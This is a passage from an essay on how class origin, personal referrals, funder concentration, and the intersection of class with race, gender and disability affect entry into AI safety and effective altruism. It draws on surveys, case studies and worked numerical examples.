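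### What guidelines for inclusive events can change

According to its equality policy, CSER's working group on wellbeing, inclusion, diversity and equality developed guidelines for organising inclusive events. The policy doesn't include them, but the policy and CSER's rules for attendees show some of the centre's priorities.

The policy promises not to treat people less favourably on grounds such as age, disability, gender, race or religion. It doesn't list class origin, which is unsurprising because British equality law doesn't protect class either. The policy also opposes "all forms of unfair discrimination", but an organiser following the list would have no prompt to think about what a dinner costs or whether guests know how to dress for it.

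CSER's *Event Code of Conduct* comes closer, with a request to include people "from all backgrounds" and a rule against insulting attendees or speaking down to them. The code would cover the head waiter's remark about peasants, but it would do little for a guest whom people treat politely but don't invite back.

Other organisations have been more specific. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Guidelines for Organising a Diverse Conference or Workshop* (2023) list first-generation students and people from poorer backgrounds among the groups organisers should consider. CaSDaR's *Inclusive Event Guidelines* require plain English and spelled-out acronyms in publicity, a rule that would also suit AI safety. Within effective altruism, Giving What We Can and One for the World have made their *Guide to Safe and Inclusive Events by GWWC and OFTW* public so that other groups can use it as an example.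 CSER could help smaller organisations by publishing its own.

Churchill College gives the most practical advice about dinners. It explains the whole evening in advance, doesn't require gowns and offers to direct students to affordable clothes shops. A conference organiser could copy this in an afternoon. It would remove most of the worry about knowing the rules, though it wouldn't solve the harder problem of feeling at ease with important strangers.

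Darwin's rule that hosts must guide their guests through the evening deals with that better, if hosts take it seriously. Conference organisers could likewise give each newcomer a host. They could also assign seats at a dinner on existential risk so that a first-time attendee sits next to someone whose work she wants to discuss, much as Oxford may have seated promising academics next to rich donors.

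## Personal networks, referrals and dependence on a few funders

A contact made at dinner may mention a job before anyone advertises it, write a reference, or know of a spare room near the office. People from well-connected families start with more of what Bourdieu called social capital. But students can also make useful contacts through a university group or an online forum, so a person's contacts in AI safety are weak evidence of what their parents did for a living.

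### How contacts turn into opportunities

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports Jared Kaplan's account of how he and Dario Amodei, both founders of Anthropic, first bonded. They were doctoral students sharing a car to an event run by an academic fellowship, and on the way they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. They might have become friends anyway, but they shared that ride because of the fellowship.

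Most contacts help in more ordinary ways. Someone who hears early that a team plans to hire has extra weeks to prepare. A mentor can suggest a project that is likely to work and introduce co-authors whose names strengthen the next application. A friend who has won a grant can explain what the funder wants and read a draft. A friend may also offer a room in a shared house without requiring a large deposit or a guarantor.

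These advantages compound, just as small differences do along the usual route into the field. In an invented example, 1,000 people with contacts and 1,000 equally able people without them try to enter the field. Half of the connected group pass each of four stages, while the others pass at 80% of that rate:

| Stage | With contacts | Without contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hear of an opening in time | 500 | 400 |
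| Find someone to write a reference | 250 | 160 |
| Find a mentor | 125 | 64 |
| Get a grant or job | 63 | 26 |

If people without contacts succeed at 80% of the other group's rate at each of four stages, their overall success rate is 41% of the other group's (0.8⁴). At a single stage, a programme that accepts 50 of 100 applicants with contacts would be expected to accept 40 of 100 without them, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Making one stage equal would raise the overall figure only to 51%.

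Real careers are less regular than this. One well-placed friend might help at all four stages, which would make the gap larger. But people also make contacts as they go, so someone who gets through the first two stages may have as many as anyone else by the third.

### How people got involved in effective altruism

Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey most often said they first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%). Of the 201 people who described their contact, about a third named a friend and 17% a relative or partner. Rethink Priorities classified 1,196 people's accounts of how they first heard of the movement, and 45% of the accounts involved no outreach by effective altruists.

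Contacts matter even more for getting involved. About 45% of respondents said personal contact had been important for this, up from about 30% between 2014 and 2020. The figure was 61% among highly engaged members and 27% among less engaged ones. Personal contact may make people more engaged, but engaged members may also make more contacts, since someone who attends conferences will meet more members than someone who gives to charity from home.

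Women relied on contacts more than men did. About 25% of women first heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men, and 52% of women said personal contact was important for getting involved, compared with 43% of men. Men more often came through blogs and forums such as Astral Codex Ten and LessWrong. Women who don't read those sites or know a member may therefore be especially unlikely to hear of the movement.

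Respondents who were not white were more likely to use sources that anyone can find online. Among them, 22% first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of white respondents. They were also about twice as likely to say that the movement's virtual courses had been important (12% compared with 6%). This is encouraging for public courses, but the survey missed people who took a course and then stopped being involved. 80,000 Hours also sent many people to the survey. Without them, the share of respondents overall who called 80,000 Hours important falls from 59% to 53%.

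The published results don't compare people by class origin, and contacts could matter more or less for getting a job in AI safety than for joining effective altruism.

Many fellows at the 2023 ERA fellowship in Cambridge valued contact with one another most. ERA thought that mentors, research managers and other fellows had done more to connect people with the field than its 34 speaker events had. One fellow, though, said that meeting a speaker had helped them consider a job at the speaker's institution. An eight-week fellowship like this could make up for not having the contacts that other people had gained at university.

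### Ahmed and colleagues' study

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied from outside how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They analysed four of its activities: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they first looked at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange collapsed in 2022. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field and found most of them very earnest.

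The researchers concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its social and intellectual activities support each other. A computer science student might join a campus group, read the recommended books, take a job at a technology company because of the group's discussions, and then read safety research on the same forums. The community had its own philanthropies, nonprofits and think tanks, but it also relied on a lot of unpaid work. People who can afford to do that work have more chances to become known through it.

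In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described the community as tight-knit and well placed to have influence even before the new money arrived, but some people had only loose ties to it. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a semester off teaching and gave no more thought to where the money came from. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise but told Ahmed that they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas.

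The study is more convincing about how these activities connect than about how closed the community is. Researchers who start from one donor's grants will find people that donor has already connected. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. The study was meant to describe a culture, not to count how many jobs go to friends of current staff.

It is hard to measure how closed the field is. *What holds AI safety together* examines co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers. A commenter objected that the selection reflected what a few well-known people and institutions treat as canon. About 5,000 papers cited one of the 200, so the wider literature was far larger. The researchers replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions and asked for suggestions to balance theirs. A sample built around famous authors tends to make the field look more closely knit than it is.

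### Two outsiders in 2026

In 2026, two people who had tried to enter the field from outside wrote about their experiences. One, in Bangalore, had worked in business software and had no research credentials. This person completed a CEA career bootcamp in June, after about three months' contact with effective altruism and AI safety.

The writer found the field livelier than almost any other professional community they had encountered, and said the bootcamp had shown them opportunities they would otherwise have found slowly or missed. But they found it hard to keep up the momentum afterwards. They compared the field to a fashionable part of town whose cafés most people can talk about online but can't enter. They suspected people still shared many opportunities in private conversations. They also thought efforts to widen the field had concentrated on race and gender and neglected geography,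 class and education.

Others in the cohort had said similar things. The writer presented these only as observations, invited corrections, and wanted to know where the jobs for generalists were. The writer was also testing a project that arranges introductions, and so had some stake in the idea that introductions are what people lack.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, the other account, is angrier. In it, a product designer writing under a pseudonym describes a year spent in the overlap between AI safety and animal welfare. She entered through a public hackathon, which led to a fellowship and a working product. One organisation then turned her down three times in nine months, she writes, while describing her product in its fundraising material and asking her to volunteer as a graphic designer. A course provider rejected her from its technical course, recommended the non-technical one, and rejected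 her from that two days later.

She complains that applicants need to name people who will vouch for them, and that the same people reappear "first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders". At one organisation that rejected her, she counted two women among 31 technical staff. If women made up 10% of the people qualified for such jobs, as they did in the AE Studio survey of alignment researchers, a team that size would have two or fewer women about 39% of the time. If they made up 20%, the chance would be about 4%. We therefore can't tell from the count whether hiring was biased or few women applied.

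She also says that if three in four people refer candidates of their own gender, referrals in a movement that is 70% male will create a closed loop of men. She gives no source for the three-in-four figure, and her conclusion does not follow from it. If men and women both refer their own gender 75% of the time, 100 members making one referral each would refer 60 men and 40 women, which is more balanced than the movement. But if men refer men 85% of the time and women refer women only half the time, about three in four referrals are still to the same gender, and men receive about 75% of all referrals. The effect therefore depends on the separate rates for men and women, and nobody has published those for AI safety, or the equivalent rates for people of different class origins.

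The designer did not name the organisations, so readers can't hear their side. The organisations may have had stronger applicants or wanted different skills. She had a well-paid job and later won an award elsewhere that funds her next project, so she is not an example of someone excluded by poverty.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One reader told Transformer that most of the criticism was a few years out of date. Programmes once recruited mainly among effective altruists and rationalists (a community centred on LessWrong), but most now recruit more widely, and BlueDot Impact pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another argued that insularity allows a field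 to move quickly.

The two outsiders' experiences partly support the first reply, because both got their start through something open to strangers. Their difficulties came later, when they needed a job or a place on a longer programme.

### Depending on a few funders

A closed network does more harm when few organisations fund the field. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much in AI safety grants as the next largest funder. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Britain's AI Security Institute.

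Even a rich funder may have too few people to read proposals, which gives busy grantmakers an obvious reason to start with people they know. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. He added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund.

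Uncertain funding can leave a programme's staff unpaid. An organiser of AI Safety Camp, a low-cost training programme, wrote in a discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* that the team had received no income for running an edition with 150 participants, and wanted back pay to restore their savings. A former participant argued in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the camp was "incredibly cheap" and did things other programmes did not. Only people who can live without a salary for months can keep such a programme going, so unreliable funding also affects who can organise and teach.

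A second funder helps an applicant only if it decides independently of the first. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance with each of three funders. The chance of at least one grant is 66% if the funders decide independently, but still 30% if all three follow the same adviser. A researcher with family money could be refused by all three and try again next year, whereas someone who needs the grant to pay rent might leave the field.

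One reader who replied to Transformer said that researchers who can't support themselves have to shape their plans to appeal to someone who will cover their living costs. The reader recommended several sources of income, perhaps including paid work unrelated to the research, but admitted that this takes more time and effort. It is also harder for anyone who already has children or a second job.

According to Pollard, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, and many employees may become donors once they can sell their shares next spring. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects Silicon Valley to become the centre of philanthropy. Hundreds of new donors could give a rejected applicant many more places to ask for funding, but the applicant gains little if those donors all rely on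 the same few advisers. A critic of Anthropic may also not want to depend on people who made their fortunes there.

### Cremer and Kemp's experience of publishing criticism

Dependence can also make people afraid to disagree. In 2021 two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published a paper criticising the dominant approach to existential risk as unrigorous and undemocratic. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the draft had reached version 28. Cremer wrote that the process had cost them "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

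By Cremer's account, some senior scholars privately warned her and her co-author that criticising central figures could end their chances of funding from effective altruists. Some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Others in the movement thanked the pair privately but did not want their own names connected with the paper. She also said that many effective altruists judged the arguments on their merits and helped improve them.

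She did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a leading longtermist, replied that it pained him to hear what had happened. He said he was keen to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and asked anyone who wanted money for it to write to him. One reader called the reply "beautifully accepting". The field did not shut Kemp out altogether either. ERA had him speak to its new fellows in 2023, though it was deliberately inviting critics.

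MacAskill's offer is good evidence that at least one prominent person welcomed criticism. It does less to remove the fear, because a researcher can't be sure that the next grantmaker will welcome it too, and may never learn why an application failed. Some of the people Beard and Levy interviewed had likewise become unwilling to ask certain bodies for money. Researchers who don't apply lose potential grants even if no funder punishes anyone.

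Neither Cremer's account nor MacAskill's reply is about class. But people with a permanent post or parents who could help them can more easily risk losing a grant, so in a field where people fear for their funding, those with neither will probably voice less criticism.

### When work, housing and social life overlap

Some of the most serious complaints concern sexual misconduct. In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had made allegations ranging from harassment to sexual assault. It interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others and against messages and documents from the time. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs.

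One woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She was surprised to learn that she would be staying at his home, and said he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Someone with money could have left for a hotel, but the man would still have had influence over their career.

Another case involved a shared house in San Francisco, where high rents encourage people to live together. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house hosted the movement's events. A woman accused one of the house's two leaders of sexual misconduct. His female co-leader, who described her own bad experience with him, raised the accusation with the other residents. Both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied the allegations and accused his co-leader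 of using them to keep control of the house. A mediator recommended that both leaders step down, but only he did. People who took a side could lose friends and professional contacts as well as their home.

Julia Wise, who works on community wellbeing at CEA, told TIME that there had been cases of harassment and that she received roughly 20 complaints a year, some only about uncomfortable comments. She questioned whether the movement was to blame, since such things happen in every social group and it is hard to separate a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area. The movement has no list of members, so nobody can calculate a complaint rate to compare with other groups.

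The article led a man described in one of its paragraphs to apologise publicly. In *A statement and an apology* (2023), he also wrote about his blind spots concerning attraction and power. Lucretia, one of the women who spoke to TIME, published her own account, *Why I spoke to TIME magazine*. She thanked members of the movement who had encouraged her to speak, criticised the media's distortions, and warned that Silicon Valley in general can be brutal for women.

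The reporting is about gender and power, and its connection to class is an inference. A newcomer whose landlord, friends and future referees belong to the same circle has a lot to lose by complaining. She can complain more freely if she can afford to move out and wait for another job.

### Why people rely on referrals

Despite these risks, selectors have good reasons to ask people they trust. Reviewers at large programmes such as SPAR have little time for each application, and they can get a colleague's opinion in minutes. A supervisor who has watched someone work for a year also knows things that a two-hour test can't measure, such as whether the person admits mistakes.

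Independent checks on published research are also rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but employers who can't rely on such checks will put more weight on the opinion of a colleague who knows how the applicant works.

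Some jobs also require trust in a person's intentions. Staff may see details of dangerous capabilities, or learn things that would help them start a company that speeds up AI development. One forum member worried that people who left to start such companies would make others less willing to share information and make it harder for their former organisation to raise money. A mutual acquaintance can offer some reassurance about a candidate's intentions, although friends can misjudge each other.

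In an invented example, 10% of applicants would do excellent work, and a researcher recommends 60% of the excellent applicants they know and 10% of the others they know. An applicant with a recommendation then has a 40% chance of being excellent, so the selector is right to take it seriously. An applicant the researcher knows but doesn't recommend has only about a 5% chance, while a stranger to the researcher still has a 10% chance, so it is a mistake to treat the two alike.

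A programme can avoid this by asking for references only after it has scored a work sample. It could also accept a reference from a manager outside the field, who may know nothing about AI but can describe how the applicant works.

### Open calls and public courses

An open call for proposals lets people with no connection to a funder see what it wants to fund. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed research areas that the funder thought promising. Britain's AI Security Institute also ran a large call. According to one of the replies to Transformer, it had £15 million to give and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to.

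The wording of a call for proposals can still limit who applies. Bo and colleagues argue that calls framed around technical topics discourage researchers who study people from writing proposals, and give the institute's Alignment Project and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants as examples. A funder that looks only at its rejection rates will miss these researchers. An open call may also do little for newcomers if the reviewers know half of the applicants personally, or if winning proposals tend to have a famous co-author.

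Public courses reach people earlier, but they can have selective admissions too, as the designer found. Recordings and remote talks avoid this. ERA let people from groups in Latin America and elsewhere join its introductory workshop and noticed no loss of quality. Many of its events were remote and cost almost nothing to organise, and ERA suggested opening similar ones to a much wider audience. But remote participants would miss much of the contact with other fellows that the people in Cambridge valued most.

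A course could therefore add introductions at the end, which is when the Bangalore writer found that momentum faded. To test whether they help, an organiser could introduce each graduate in a randomly chosen half to three people working in the field, then compare how many in each half had paid work in the field a year later.

In a few areas, newcomers can show their ability without knowing anyone. *Math for AI safety* offers open problems to any mathematician who wants to try them, and points to an online collection of computer-checked proofs that includes submitted solutions. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whom they know. But newcomers first have to learn the mathematics, and a proof doesn't show whether its author would be good at choosing problems or working in a team. For a first research project, *Math for AI safety* directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, where they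 again have to compete for a mentor.

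## How class combines with race, gender and disability

Surveys of effective altruists report gender and race in separate tables, and give a figure for parents' education from only one year. These figures don't show how working-class women fare compared with working-class men, or whether a Black researcher with rich parents meets fewer obstacles than one with poor parents. To find out, researchers have to look at two categories at once, because separate figures can hide what happens to people in both groups.

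### The General Motors case

The best-known account of this problem comes from American law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The five women argued that the seniority system continued the effects of past discrimination.

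The court would not let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. They could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not "a combination of both". Because General Motors had hired women before 1964, the court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to continue, but those women were white. The court also dismissed the race claim and recommended combining it with another race case against the company, although the plaintiffs had said that theirs was not purely a race claim.

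Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. A car from either road can hit a Black woman standing in the middle, or cars from both can hit her at once, and the skid marks don't always show which driver was responsible. Similarly, class, gender or both could explain why the colleagues of Margaret, the working-class lecturer, praised her ideas only when a professor repeated them.

Crenshaw used the term intersectionality to describe how race, gender, class and other categories combine, with effects that studying each alone may miss. In her account, Black women sometimes meet the same discrimination as white women or Black men, sometimes both kinds together, and sometimes a kind that affects only Black women.

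### Effects that add up and effects that interact

In an invented example, a fellowship accepts these shares of equally able applicants:

| | A parent has a degree | No parent has a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 15% |
| Women | 16% | ? |

If the two disadvantages simply add up, women without a graduate parent lose five percentage points for class and four for gender, so the fellowship accepts 11% of them. If it accepts only 5%, class and gender interact. The usual measure of this is a difference of differences:

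Interaction = (class gap among men) − (class gap among women)

Here the interaction is (20 − 15) − (16 − 5), or −6 percentage points, which means that the class gap is six points wider among women than among men. An interaction of zero would mean that the effects of class and gender simply add together. If the acceptance rate for the women in the last cell were 15% instead of 5%, the interaction would be +4 points, because class would make less difference to women than to men.

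Whether class and gender interact can depend on how analysts measure the gap. Suppose 40% of men with a graduate parent are accepted and 20% of men without one, while the rates for women are 20% and 10%. Not having a graduate parent then halves the chance of getting in for both sexes, so there is no interaction in relative terms. But the class gap is 20 percentage points among men and 10 among women, so there is an interaction in absolute terms. An interaction is more convincing if it appears on both measures.

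### An experiment with law firms

In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016), the sociologists Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik tested how class and gender combine in hiring. They sent 316 offices of large American law firms fictional applications for summer jobs, which often lead to permanent offers.

ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* describes the small signs of class. A higher-class applicant had been on the college sailing team, liked polo and classical music, and had mentored first-year law students. A lower-class applicant had run track, liked pick-up soccer and country music, and had mentored students who were the first in their families to attend college. Both had won an athletic award, but the lower-class applicant's was for athletes on financial aid.

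The firms sent 22 interview invitations. The rates below assume that each group had about 79 applications:

| Applicants | Invitations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-class men | 13 | 16.5% |
| Lower-class men | 1 | 1.3% |
| Higher-class women | 3 | 3.8% |
| Lower-class women | 5 | 6.3% |

The class gap was 15.2 points among men (16.5 − 1.3) and −2.5 points among women (3.8 − 6.3). The interaction between class and gender is the difference between these gaps, 17.7 percentage points. The interaction also appears in relative terms, since higher-class men did 13 times as well as lower-class men, while higher-class women did worse than lower-class women.

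In Rivera and Tilcsik's study, about 10% of higher-class applicants and 4% of lower-class applicants got an interview. From these figures alone, the researchers might have concluded that a privileged background helps everyone.

With so few invitations, it is uncertain how much the effect of class differed between men and women, and anything from about 7 to 29 percentage points is plausible. The advantage for higher-class men is unlikely to be luck, because if class made no difference, a split at least as uneven as their 13 to 1 lead would occur less than once in 500 times. But a split among the women at least as uneven as the 5 to 3 observed would occur about 70% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that signs of a privileged background helped men, but not that they hurt women.

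The researchers also surveyed 210 practising lawyers and interviewed 20 responsible for hiring, according to Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*. The lawyers thought higher-class applicants fitted better with the firms' culture and clients. But they suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a demanding full-time career, which cancelled out the advantage.

Applying the 17.7 points to AI safety would be a mistake. Large law firms sell their services to rich clients and may want staff who resemble them, whereas a safety nonprofit has few such clients. Fellowships often set work tests, from which selectors learn more than they would from an applicant's hobbies. The experiment also used American law students and measured only interview invitations. The suspicion about commitment might apply at an AI company with long hours, but nobody has checked.

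The field's own figures could easily hide a similar pattern. Men and women passed selection for the MATS fellowship at nearly the same rate, 8.2% and 7.8%. Suppose 70% of the applicants of each sex had a graduate parent. Men could have passed at a rate of 10% with such a parent and 4% without, and women at 7.5% and 8.5%. These invented rates give the published overall rates, despite a six-point class gap among the men and a one-point gap in the opposite direction among the women. If MATS had asked about parents' education, its last four cohorts would have been large enough to reveal a pattern like this.

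Most organisations in the field are much smaller than MATS, and interactions are hard to measure in small groups. With four groups of equal size, an interaction has twice the margin of error of a comparison between men and women, so a survey needs four times as many people to measure it as precisely.

Crenshaw describes the case of Moore, a Black woman who sued Hughes Helicopters, alleging race and sex discrimination in promotions. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court ruled that she could not represent all women, and she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. They had held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisor posts over three years. But the company had so few Black women that promoting two more would have met the number the court expected, so the court found no proof of discrimination.

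### What effective altruists are unhappy about

Nobody has run an experiment like the law firm one on effective altruists, but one survey asked what made them unhappy with their movement. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people who took part in December 2023 and early January 2024, 304 of whom wrote down reasons for dissatisfaction.

The researchers sorted these comments into categories. The most common, "justice, equity, inclusion and diversity", came up in 38% of comments, or about 116 people, which is 29% of everyone who took the survey. It covered requests for a wider mix of people and complaints about racism, sexism or too much focus on the United States, Britain and the young. It also included a few comments objecting that the movement paid too much attention to such issues.

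Women and other respondents who were not men were more likely than men to mention diversity. They were also more likely to object to how the movement chooses its causes, and to its focus on AI, existential risk and the far future. Men more often mentioned scandals, leadership and poor reasoning. Some of the shortage of women in AI safety may therefore reflect disagreement about priorities, which making the field easier to enter wouldn't change.

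The survey is much less informative about race. Rethink Priorities said it would be even more cautious about racial differences because so few respondents were not white. If their share was the same as in the 2022 EA Survey, about 67 of the 304 people who commented were not white. In a group that small, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The group was also varied, since many were Asian and they lived in different countries.

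The way respondents were recruited may have exaggerated concern about diversity. Some came from a forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, and they were more likely to mention diversity than those recruited through an email to earlier survey-takers.

The categories also separate class from other kinds of diversity. Comments about a focus on certain universities and educational backgrounds were categorised as "elitism", while the examples of diversity were gender, age, race and country. A comment could belong to both categories, but the published results don't show how many did. They also have no breakdown by class origin, so it is unclear whether working-class women had different complaints from other women.

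Other measures show smaller differences between men and women. *EA Survey 2022* found mostly no gender differences in how people thought the movement had affected their mental health. Wise (2025), in *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA*, reports that women and non-binary people rated the movement's main conference 4.46 out of 5 for how welcoming it was and men rated it 4.56, a difference that was not statistically significant.

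Wise also describes attendance records from London for 2016 to 2018. Women were as likely as men to come to one event, but less likely to return. They came to talks and reading groups about as often as men, but much less often to social events and strategy meetings. If people make contacts and decisions mainly there, similar attendance at talks could hide a good deal of marginalisation. The records don't show why women stayed away.

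### Bostrom's email

People in the movement had argued publicly about race earlier in 2023. That January, Nick Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s. The email went to a mailing list for Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In it, he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

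Bostrom repudiated the email and wrote that it had never represented his views. Critics objected that he left open whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. CEA condemned what he had written. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Members of the movement also responded publicly, and Wise lists posts by Habiba Banu and Cinera.

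Nobody seems to have measured whether the email or the apology put people off joining the field. Almost a year later, the scandals that Rethink Priorities counted in its survey comments included the collapse of FTX, harassment and the purchase of Wytham Abbey, but not the email. This is weak evidence that people had stopped caring, because recent events probably came to mind more easily, Rethink Priorities may have counted comments on the email under diversity, and anyone who left because of the email was unlikely to take the survey.

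A Black student from a poor family might reasonably react more strongly to the email than one from a rich family. Both could find it insulting, but the poorer student also has more to lose by choosing a small field whose leading figures might doubt her ability. This is only a guess about how race and class could interact, and the richer student may instead be quicker to leave because she may have more alternatives.

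### Anti-Blackness and the field's roots

Some critics think that racism shaped AI safety from the start. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that the field leaves out harm to Black people because of where its ideas came from. It draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. On this view, people in the field count something as a catastrophe only if it would reach people like him, and class other harms as "bias". Wynter's critique therefore concerns class as well as race.

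Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. 1.8% of ethics papers did so, and at that rate about 40 safety papers would have.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The researchers counted work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI, so many papers about race could not count as safety. They acknowledge this and say they also used measures that don't depend on the classification, but one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it.

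Their check on vocabulary is better, because it covers papers of both kinds. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that toxic-language filters treat speakers of African American English unfairly. These filters are a safety measure, yet the researchers described the damage only as an ethical problem.

The figures still can't show why this happens, because the same pattern would appear if safety and ethics researchers had simply divided the topics between them. The study also left out workshops, preprints and industry reports, where a lot of safety work appears. Only 28 of the conference papers were about deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods of controlling AI, even though these are the field's central concerns.

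Silva and Oduro take their history from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and several related movements to early 20th-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Torres also co-wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Some of the personal links are real. Bostrom was both a leading transhumanist and a founder of existential risk studies, and he sent his racist email to a transhumanist list.

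But a field's origins are a poor guide to what its members now believe. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet researchers now use their methods to expose racial bias. Many people came to AI safety from machine learning or computer security and may never have read any transhumanist writing. Effective altruism also fits the account badly, because its early members raised money mainly to fight global poverty, and much of it went to people in Africa. A critic could fairly object that those people had no say in how the movement spent its money, but this is a complaint about power and doesn't establish a link with eugenics.

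The study covers which topics researchers choose, not who the researchers are. A field could have many Black researchers and publish little about race, or the reverse.

### Disability

Disabled people have their own reasons to distrust transhumanism. In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) point out that a project to perfect human beings would probably try to remove disabled people's differences first. Many disabled people say they would rather have respect and practical support. Sheri Wells-Jensen is blind, and SJ Beard, who also studied inclusion in the field with Suzy Levy, is legally blind and neurodivergent, meaning that Beard's brain works differently from most people's, as in autism or ADHD.

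Wells-Jensen visited a school drama class where the students, who had just heard her talk about inclusion, had to improvise a scene about a fire with a blind companion in the room. In every version, someone rescued the blind person. None of the students considered that if the lights failed and the room filled with smoke, a person used to moving around without sight could be the best guide out.

The story illustrates what disability activists call the social model. Under this model, a wheelchair user can't enter a building because someone built stairs where a ramp would have worked as well. A medical model would locate the cause in her body. The social model is useful here because it draws attention to things an organiser can change, such as the venue or the application format. It is less helpful for someone whose main problem is pain or exhaustion, which a ramp won't relieve.

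Wells-Jensen and Beard also argue that the field would gain from including disabled people. They think people who have had to adapt to a world built for others may often be open-minded and accept the role of chance, traits that good forecasters tend to have. As far as they know, nobody has tested this. They make a similar case for space travel, where every astronaut has to adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

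There is very little data on disabled people in existential risk work. The only figures Wells-Jensen and Beard knew of came from a survey of readers of *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with effective altruists and rationalists, who reported unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. Most of those readers presumably don't work on existential risk. The survey also left out physical and sensory disabilities, so the field could have many autistic researchers but very few who use a wheelchair.

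Wells-Jensen and Beard list poor people among the other groups that society excludes, and write that these groups face different challenges but "the same processes of marginalisation and exclusion". It is doubtful that the processes are the same, because removing one group's barriers can leave another's in place. A bigger stipend, for example, helps an applicant who can't pay the rent but doesn't make a website work with a blind applicant's screen reader.

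Money can determine how much a disability matters, though. Suppose a newcomer to the 13-week programme in London needs a step-free flat to herself. At the average one-bedroom rent of £1,620, the deposit and first month's rent come to £3,489, compared with £2,158 for an average room in inner London. If her parents can lend her the extra £1,331, her disability means only some extra paperwork. If they can't, she may have to turn down the place. A non-disabled newcomer from an equally poor family might just manage the smaller sum.

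Stephen Hawking, who helped establish the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is the field's most famous disabled scientist. Wells-Jensen and Beard emphasise that he received the support he needed to keep working, and that this is rare. By their figures, disabled people earn only 2% of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, though they make up 20% of the world's population by some estimates. This gap somewhat overstates the barriers, because many people become disabled long after the usual age for taking a doctorate.

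### What effective altruists have tried

Effective altruists have been trying to widen their movement for about a decade. Wise compiled her history of these efforts partly because someone considering a diversity project didn't know what others had already done. She lists dozens, most of them about gender, race or country.

From about 2018 the movement's conferences held meetups for women and non-binary people, for people of colour, and for people who grew up with little money or were the first in their family to attend university. Magnify Mentoring, founded in 2019, began by supporting women, non-binary people and trans people in their careers. Athena, a mentorship programme for women in AI alignment research, started in 2024. In 2022 CEA offered travel money to many conference attendees, which helped people in poorer countries and poorer people in rich ones. It cut back when funding became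 scarce after FTX collapsed.

Employers also changed how they recruited. Some asked staff to suggest candidates from under-represented groups, relied more on trial tasks, or hid applicants' names in the first stage. Several organisations told Wise that hiding names did not seem to help more people from under-represented groups get through. One had kept vacancies open until suitable candidates from these groups applied, but stopped because the lack of staff was hurting its programmes. At some organisations, these practices made the staff more diverse overall, though not necessarily the leadership.

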